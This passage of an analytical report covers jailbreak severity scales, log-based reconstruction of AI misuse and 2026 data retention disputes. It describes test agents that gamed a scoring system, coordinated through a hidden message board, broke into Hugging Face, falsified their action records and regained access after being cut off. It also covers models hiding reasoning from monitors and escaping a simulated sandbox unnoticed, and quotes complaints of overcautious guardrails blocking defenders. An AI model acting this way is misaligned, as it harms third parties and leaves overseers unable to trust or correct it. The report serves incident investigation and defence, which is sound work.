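The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting success against the number of repeated requests, because a low risk per attempt does not guarantee safety against many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real risk here is probably much lower. Anthropic says that what the model may still reveal isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred attempts from one account should attract attention.

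Moussouris was unhappy with the tighter safeguards. After the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders while the software flaws remain.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

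| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
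| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different kinds of skill. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if even expert hackers benefit from it, and high on ease of weaponisation if using it takes little expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal and still score low on ease because only a skilled prompter can make it work.

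The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known problems.

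Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest severity ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Help with SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 if it comes straight from widely available tutorials.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also have no capability gain and would get CJS-0, the lowest grade on the scale, even though this jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for nineteen days. Anthropic's argument in June that other models could do the same would decide the grade. That argument is sound in principle, but the whole grade depends on the first score, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the assessor has wrongly set that score at zero.

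Adding the scores causes a different problem, because a low total can hide a serious threat. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A public prompt that gives novices modest help with many kinds of attack might score 1 for gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. A confidential technique that gives experts a major new capability against one type of industrial system, but is hard to use, might score 4 for gain and 1, 1 and 0 on the others, for a total of 6. The public prompt may well be more urgent to fix, but if a hostile team already has the confidential technique, its lower total is badly misleading. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes a similar objection to single figures for attack success, and recommends reporting compliance, potential harm and cost separately.

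### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's Log4Shell example also shows how the scoring rules work together. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record events. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that the flaw let hackers run almost any code on an affected system, and that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

The capability gain would be high if a jailbroken model found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely deployed software, and it would count as very hard to find if no other tool could find it. Anthropic gives almost exactly this case as a reason to raise the level, so the assessor could grade the jailbreak well above the level its total indicates.

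The same answer would rate CJS-0 today. The rule against lowering a level only stops an assessor from marking down a score that the rubric has just produced, so a later assessment can still produce a lower score because the tools have improved. A developer that waited a year before grading a jailbreak could truthfully report CJS-0 for a technique that would have rated far higher when attackers were using it. Each grade should therefore come with a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Anthropic's tests for Fable 5 largely avoid this problem because the company ran them within weeks.

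### The CNAS axes and other scales

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's. It also has four axes:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a single domain, or across several domains.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an AI agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is mild or already available to help with severe harms otherwise out of reach.
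- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth axis but extends beyond cyber attacks. If a technique got a model to help with both hacking and biological weapons, the biological part would not raise its score on the CJS scale. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain, and diffusion combines discoverability with some of what Anthropic counts as ease of weaponisation.

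Anthropic's scale has no equivalent of depth, which is a real omission. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used AI to run its intrusions, and a jailbreak that failed after one answer would have been much less useful to it. In the Amazon case, the researchers had to do several steps by hand, which suggests limited depth.

Diffusion can change quickly. On 11 June the Amazon technique was in a report the company was sharing privately with officials. By 15 June Fortune (2026) had printed its wording, though by then nobody could try it on Fable 5. In another sense the technique had never been secret, because Moussouris described it as an ordinary request from a defender. If so, many programmers probably made similar requests between 9 and 12 June without knowing they were using a jailbreak, and they would make up most of any count of people who had used the technique.

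CNAS does not combine its four axes into a single score. Readers can therefore see whether the concern comes mainly from danger or from wide circulation, but two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about what to do. CNAS puts more weight on who assesses the jailbreak, and wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry.

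An assessor who tests only the reported prompt, and not variants of it, may judge a jailbreak to be narrow when a skilled attacker could easily broaden it. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four models, and 63 of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When experts chose the combinations, 500 attempts produced 385 universal jailbreaks, and these were more likely to work in three or more domains. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the tests left out techniques that adapt to the model's responses, and such techniques can be more powerful.

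0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks out of 10 and gives a lot of weight to how many models they affect. Under the formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the share of vendors affected makes up 25% of the score and the share of models affected another 15%. The rest depends on the range of subjects and the danger of the output. A technique that affected one of six vendors and one of ten models would get about 0.6 points for its reach, while one that affected all of them would get 4.

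Anthropic's scale can give the opposite result. If every model gives the same answer, jailbreaking any one of them adds little, so the capability gain is low. A technique that works everywhere is a problem for the whole industry, and 0DIN's score reflects that. Anthropic's approach is better for estimating the damage from one model, but it can leave nobody accountable for the harm. If five companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that jailbreaking its own model gave attackers nothing new, because the other four were available.

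### Who grades, and who has adopted the scale

Anthropic wrote the draft scale with its partners and applies it to its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to work on it and extend it to other dangerous domains, but they object to developers grading themselves. They propose letting researchers who disagree with a grade appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading.

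They give Anthropic some credit for its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. This lets outsiders challenge a grade in public. Other companies may never grade a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

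Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale maintained by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility. It would prefer the work to move to an industry body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its writer is a founding member of that project. Anthropic is also represented on the project, so moving the scale there would reduce the company's influence but not remove it.

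In late November 2026, Anthropic's published scale was still labeled an "early draft", and by early December there was no public sign that CAISI or another developer had adopted it. The White House completed a framework in August for testing models before release, but The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes tests of offensive capability, not jailbreak severity. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies will see the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes a severity scale.

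### Severity is not damage

Software security teams have found that severity is a poor measure of risk. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's scale, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also use a system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

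The jailbreak scales also have no axis that records how many people used a technique, what they asked for, or what they did with the answers. The White House talks had included "practical consequences" among the things to measure, but no axis on Anthropic's scale covers them. Anthropic does mention active use in its example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that somebody is using to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks. Evidence of use could presumably also justify raising a grade, since the list of reasons for doing so is open-ended.

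Two of Anthropic's axes, discoverability and ease of weaponisation, can mislead an assessor who is looking back at a known attacker. They describe obstacles that an attacker who has used the jailbreak successfully has already overcome. How much that attacker benefited depends on the jailbreak's capability gain and, if they attempted several kinds of task, its breadth. Discoverability and ease of weaponisation instead help the assessor estimate how many undetected users there may have been and how skilled they would have needed to be.

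A damage assessor can therefore use a severity grade to decide where to look and to estimate roughly how bad the worst case could be. For Fable 5, the public evidence suggests low severity, with some doubt about how the technique would have performed on harder code. Severity doesn't establish whether anyone used the technique maliciously between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic was keeping customer data for 30 days, so it should have had most of the records needed to investigate, but it did not report a search for other users in its statement of 12 June or its account of the model's return.

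## What can a developer's logs show about how it was used?

Investigators need the developer's logs, which are its stored records of requests, answers, accounts and times, to find out what people did with a jailbreak, because a severity grade describes only what it could unlock. The work has seven steps: preserve the records, date the exposure window, search the traffic from that period, link related accounts, rebuild each session, grade what the attacker obtained, and assign each finding to a tier of evidence. Mistakes in one step carry into the next, so if the search misses half the sessions, every later count will be too low, however carefully investigators grade the rest.

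### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The fullest public example of reconstruction from logs concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards off, including the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so this was not a jailbreak. But the investigators had far more records than anyone could read, and assessors will face the same problem after a serious jailbreak.

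The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program to break into using one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they could all reach. They used these messages to plan ways to fool the test's scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

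OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

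The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded what one agent wrote and did. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026) objected in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company had decided who the investigators were and what they saw. The investigators also had little time. The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

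### Preserving the records

Investigators should copy the conversations, the account records, the affected version of the model and its safeguards, the model's standing instructions, and the results that its classifiers recorded at the time. Nobody should edit this copy, and investigators should list what is missing from it.

The usual errors in preserving evidence are acting too late and repairing the system first. OpenAI avoided the second on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a clean replacement. Wiping the old system would have permanently destroyed the earlier messages.

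Agents soon built a new message board on the replacement, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. By then some agents had administrator access to the system that hosted the board, so they could have altered or deleted messages. METR thought this was unlikely because the agents had little reason to tamper with the messages and METR saw no successful attempts, but it could not rule it out. A jailbreak investigation would have the same weakness if the attacker could delete conversations from an account before the developer copied them.

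Preserving a model is of limited use if nobody can run it. OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model and withdrew it from research use, which made sense as containment but prevented METR from questioning it. After a jailbreak, assessors may need to rerun recorded requests to see what the model produces. The developer should therefore keep the affected version somewhere secure where assessors can use it under supervision.

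### Dating the exposure window

To work out when a jailbreak could have been used, investigators compare the release history of the model and its safeguards with the earliest and latest records of the jailbreak. They should report the earliest possible date of use separately from the earliest use they have found, because the jailbreak may have been used between those dates.

In OpenAI's records, the start date of the incident depends on which event is counted. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, posted the first message on 12 May, and first gained administrator access on 26 June. OpenAI chose 26 June as the start of METR's investigation, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Its figures of 1,200 and 700 agents therefore cover several days in July and are not totals for the whole incident.

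There were also warnings that could help investigators date the problem. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop. After a jailbreak, investigators should look for similar tickets and complaints, since someone may have reported the technique before anyone understood it.

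Investigators can just as easily date the end of an incident too early. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. People can likewise keep using answers they saved from a jailbreak after the developer has patched it.

### Searching past traffic

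Investigators start with known examples of the technique and search the logs for conversations that may contain it. They can look for exact phrases, for requests with a similar structure or meaning, or for dangerous answers regardless of how the user obtained them. Searching for exact phrases misses anyone who reworded or translated the technique. Searching for similar requests returns more innocent users, especially if the technique resembles ordinary work, as Moussouris said the Amazon finding did. Searching the answers can catch unknown variants, but it also returns harmless technical discussions.

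A sensible search of the logs can miss most of the relevant activity. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address or the vulnerabilities used. METR picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held only about 30% of the activity.

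For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for the address of the message board, which any agent using the board would have had in its transcript. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, which matches METR's figure of roughly 1,200 agents. METR then took another random sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and six more to an agent, but could not trace the remaining one.

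The second search worked better because it looked for something that all users of the board had in common, while the first looked for signs of the worst behaviour. Users of some jailbreaks also have something in common, such as a long block of text that they copy unchanged. If a jailbreak's users share nothing like this, no single search will find them all.

The check is useful in either case because it relies on a second set of records. METR could compare the transcripts with the message board. After a jailbreak, investigators might take model answers found elsewhere, such as on a criminal forum or a seized computer, and check whether their search of the logs finds the conversations that produced them. If the search finds only three out of ten, they should not treat its results as a complete list.

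### Using AI to read the logs

A text search could identify the agents that touched the message board, but not which of them had joined the attack. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to classify the agents' transcripts. The model read every transcript in sections and listed any entries that showed an agent attacking Hugging Face or clearly preparing to do so. METR's figure of about 700 participants comes from this classification. It includes agents that helped by looking for exposed passwords, so it is not a count of agents that broke in.

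METR ran twelve such sweeps, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each entry it selected, the model wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. A second AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote up its findings. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so most of it went unchecked.

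The searches both returned false cases and missed real ones. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions, but missed the agent that had started the message board, even though it had also falsified its record. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the definition used. It was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% in earlier estimates that used a looser one.

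METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for the analysis, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. In a jailbreak investigation, it would be safer to have a different developer's model read at least a sample of the same conversations. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to read dangerous material. METR had this problem until OpenAI provided a version without the cyber classifiers.

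The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar tool to find agents that cheat in its tests. It revised the tool several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cases people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

An invented example shows why both kinds of check are necessary. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 conversations and flags 400. Reviewers read all 400 and confirm that 240 involve the jailbreak. On a set of known cases, the tool finds 80%, which suggests a true total of about 300 (240 ÷ 0.8). But the known cases may be easier to detect than the rest, because somebody has already found them.

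The reviewers therefore also read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,600 conversations that the tool did not flag, and find no jailbreaks. When a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or about 300 missed conversations, so the total could be anywhere from 240 to about 540. Only a larger sample would narrow the range.

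### Linking accounts

Accounts that use the same jailbreak may belong to one attacker or to many people. Investigators compare payment details, network addresses, devices, working hours and the wording of requests to group accounts that one operator probably controlled. Identifying the people behind a group is a separate task.

A developer that merges accounts belonging to different people may credit a single attacker with a combination of knowledge that nobody had. If it fails to link one person's accounts, it may see five people asking harmless questions when one person was assembling a dangerous plan. Identical wording in prompts is weak evidence that accounts are linked once the wording is public, because strangers will copy it. A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence, although criminals also trade stolen cards.

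METR had a version of this problem because agents signed their messages with names they had chosen. At first the investigators were unsure whether each name always belonged to the same agent. With the more complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that the names were mostly reliable. One exception was on 13 July, when an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted under another's name.

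### Rebuilding each session

Investigators next turn the raw records into a timeline of what each user asked, what the model answered and what actions it took. This can greatly change the apparent size of an incident. The message board had 1.2 million entries, but more than a million of them were fragments of 5,855 files. The board held a little over 70,000 distinct messages and files, so a developer that reported 1.2 million "messages" would have greatly overstated the number.

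Times reconstructed from logs can be wrong. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but not times for individual actions. The investigators found points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times between them from the number of steps. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make an effect appear to come before its cause, so investigators should not rely on a single estimated time to show who taught a technique to whom.

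Records can also be incomplete or contain false entries. Most of the transcripts were missing some activity, partly because computers had reset during the test and lost it. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they ran one command when they had run another, to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but skilful falsification would be hard to detect. The investigators discovered the falsification only once they had the larger set of transcripts.

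The developer's servers normally record chatbot conversations, so a user has little opportunity to falsify the logs. Falsification is a greater risk when an agent runs commands on a computer the attacker controls, because the log may show only what that computer reported back to the model. If the log contains a message that an attack succeeded, it shows that the model received the message, but investigators still need to confirm what happened.

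### Blocked attempts, answered requests and usable answers

Once assessors have rebuilt the sessions, they can grade what the attacker obtained and count attempts, answers and useful answers separately. Suppose a search finds 10,000 requests that used a jailbreak. The classifiers blocked 9,200 of them and the model answered 800. Experts test those answers and judge that 40 would help with an attack.

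| Count | Number in the example | What it indicates | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 9,200 | What people wanted and how hard they tried | Treating attempts as damage |
| Answered requests | 800 | How often the safeguards failed | Assuming that every answer helped |
| Usable answers | 40 | What an attacker may have gained | Judging answers by how expert they sound |

A headline about 10,000 jailbreak attempts would overstate the loss by a factor of 250, since only 40 answers matter. A developer that reported only the 92% block rate would omit those 40. The 40 also need further checking, since they might all be versions of the same answer to one persistent user.

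Logs of blocked attempts are worth keeping. They may reveal an attacker's target, and someone who fails 200 times before getting an answer has shown more determination than someone who succeeds by accident. They can also reveal a partial success, if the classifier stopped an answer after the user had read the useful part.

Experts can trust a fluent but faulty answer or dismiss a short hint that the attacker needed, so two of them should grade the same sample independently and test the answer when it is safe to do so. They might test code by running it against a copy of the target in an isolated laboratory.

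OpenAI's account of the agents illustrates the difference between partial and full success. One group replaced a trusted piece of software in Artifactory with its own version, hoping that another computer would run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any computer did. Counting that replacement as a compromise of other machines would probably overstate the damage.

### Assigning the evidence to tiers

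Assessors then assign each claim to a tier, using the graded sessions and the list of gaps in the records. Applied to the OpenAI incident, the tiers might look like this:

- **Confirmed:** agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **Probable:** agents wrote certain messages after their transcripts had ended. METR identified the likely writers from names and content but could not see the actions.
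- **Possible:** agents with administrator access deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board.

Investigators most often go wrong by treating a log search that found nothing as proof that nothing happened. A finding of "no evidence of use" is strong if they had 95% of the conversations and tested their search, but weak if they had only 30%, so they should report the coverage beside the finding. They can also count the same evidence more than once, for example by treating five AI-written summaries as separate sources when all five rely on one misread transcript.

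### Matching the developer's records to the victim's

A claim is much stronger when the victim's records agree with it. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An unrelated security alert on 19 July started the investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI's models.

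On 20 July OpenAI's staff examined an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using. They found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among the files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these in response to the attack. It also said its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same storage account. Together, these findings left little doubt that the agents were involved in the attack.

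Matching details like these is more reliable than matching times. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from its side, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Hugging Face dated the agents' first command with full control of an outside computer to 04:01 that day, while OpenAI's timeline puts what appears to be the same event at 11:34. Accounts based on the same company's records can also disagree. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. An assessor would have to resolve these discrepancies to establish the exact order of events or the number of exposed accounts, but neither casts doubt on who attacked Hugging Face.

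After a jailbreak, the victim might have a copy of a malicious program, and the developer's logs might contain a conversation in which the model wrote it. An exact match between the two would be strong evidence that the attacker used the model's answer. Attackers usually change code before they use it, so investigators should also check whether the two versions share unusual features, such as odd variable names or a distinctive mistake. The features need to be unusual because one that appears in thousands of public programs is very weak evidence.

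### What the log loses when the model stops writing down its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. METR's transcripts included this reasoning, and it was the main evidence of why the agents acted as they did. It showed that most were more interested in the scoring system than in the answers to their tasks. Their commands showed that they had searched Hugging Face's private data, which on its own could have meant that they wanted the answers. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and went ahead anyway.

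OpenAI has since used the same kind of evidence to review millions of past training and test runs, and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the model behind most of the attack. It says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In a jailbreak case, the model's logged reasoning could show how it interpreted a request, which parts of its answer it was unsure about, and whether it recognised the danger. This can help an expert find mistakes in the answer. The reasoning is not evidence of what the user was thinking. If the user falsely said the request was for a school project and the model accepted this, its reasoning may repeat the claim.

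This evidence is becoming less complete. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

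Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Pachocki (2026) at OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

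Even without a record of the model's reasoning, the log of a jailbroken chatbot would contain the request and the answer, which are the most important evidence of what the attacker obtained. The missing reasoning matters more when a model acts as an agent. Investigators could see that it had attacked one company and ignored another, but might find no record of why, or of the plans it had rejected. They would have to infer these from its actions, and some agents at OpenAI had learned to falsify the record of their actions.

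Another AISI test suggests that someone who sees only an agent's actions can miss a lot. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off was asked to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. It refused to try in 64% of runs. In the attempts it carried out, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Developers that expect to investigate agents should therefore keep network and system records on machines the agents cannot reach, so that investigators can compare them with the transcript.

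## How much use do the logs miss?

Even a perfect search of the logs finds only conversations that somebody stored and that investigators can read. Investigators may learn of a jailbreak weeks after attackers began using it, and by then the developer may have deleted the records, or a customer may hold them instead. During 2026 the leading developers and their business customers argued over how much data to keep and who should keep it. Investigators can estimate some of the use they did not see, but only under assumptions that a careful attacker may have made false.

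### Where the gaps are

The simplest reason logs miss use is that companies delete them. Under its developer terms, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic normally deletes conversations with its most capable models after a similar period.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts or answers. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but if a jailbreak gets past them, the developer has no text to search afterward.

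Many companies reach a model through a reseller. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude models on their own cloud services and keep the stored conversations, so Anthropic's investigators would presumably have to ask for them. Retention terms can also differ between models in one product. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to its coding assistant Copilot, it noted that this model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there.

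Stolen credentials hide an attacker behind a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. An investigator who excludes a bank's account from the search because the bank is trustworthy will miss a thief using that account. If the stolen key belongs to a customer with zero data retention, that customer's privacy terms also apply to the thief's use.

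Attackers can also split their work across conversations and models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question looks ordinary by itself. If the attacker asks Claude the first question and a GPT model the second, neither developer's logs will contain both.

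The logs can miss what an attacker did next if the attacker switched to an open-weight model, which leaves the developer no record. An attacker might get one crucial answer from a jailbroken frontier model and spend the following month building on it with an open-weight one. The frontier developer's log would then contain the answer but no sign of whether it worked.

### The retention dispute of 2026

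When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it began requiring that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work, and a spying or extortion campaign may involve many small tasks. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

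The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it was a large change for businesses. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), it overrode existing zero-retention agreements and offered no way to opt out. A day after the release, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

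Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations, which are stored either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer may choose to share the conversation, for example to appeal a decision or help an investigation. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero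 data retention*.

Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. It entered public beta in November. Customers can store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or answers, and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself, so Anthropic is further removed from the evidence.

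The June rule is still in force, although news coverage presented all this as a reversal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum for every version of Fable 5, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says the rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. Eligible businesses may use the models with zero data retention until they can move to the new system, though Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, including in response to misuse. While the exemption lasts, Anthropic has no text to examine from some use of its most capable public models.

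### The case for keeping less

The customers had good reasons to object. Laws and professional duties restrict who may see a client's legal advice, a patient's records or a company's unpublished results, and those allowed rarely include an AI developer's reviewers. The Next Web points out that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under European data protection law.

Stored conversations are also exposed to people who have nothing to do with safety. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a court made the company keep conversations that were due for deletion, even those that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never held their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* discusses this case and notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the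 developer could reach logs on a customer's servers. Large stores of sensitive data also tempt insiders. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after police abused its data in dozens of cases.

A log of successful jailbreaks puts the dangerous answers given to many users in one place, so someone who broke into it could gain more than any single attacker did.

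The new systems meet some of these objections, but software still has to decrypt and read the conversations to scan them, so customers have to trust that it does nothing else. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that technical guarantees can replace some of that trust. One is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what program a distant computer is running. Tetali also lists "incidents" among the challenges that such designs face. A damage assessment is an especially hard challenge because investigators need to read the text that the design keeps from them.

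### What an investigator finds on day 40

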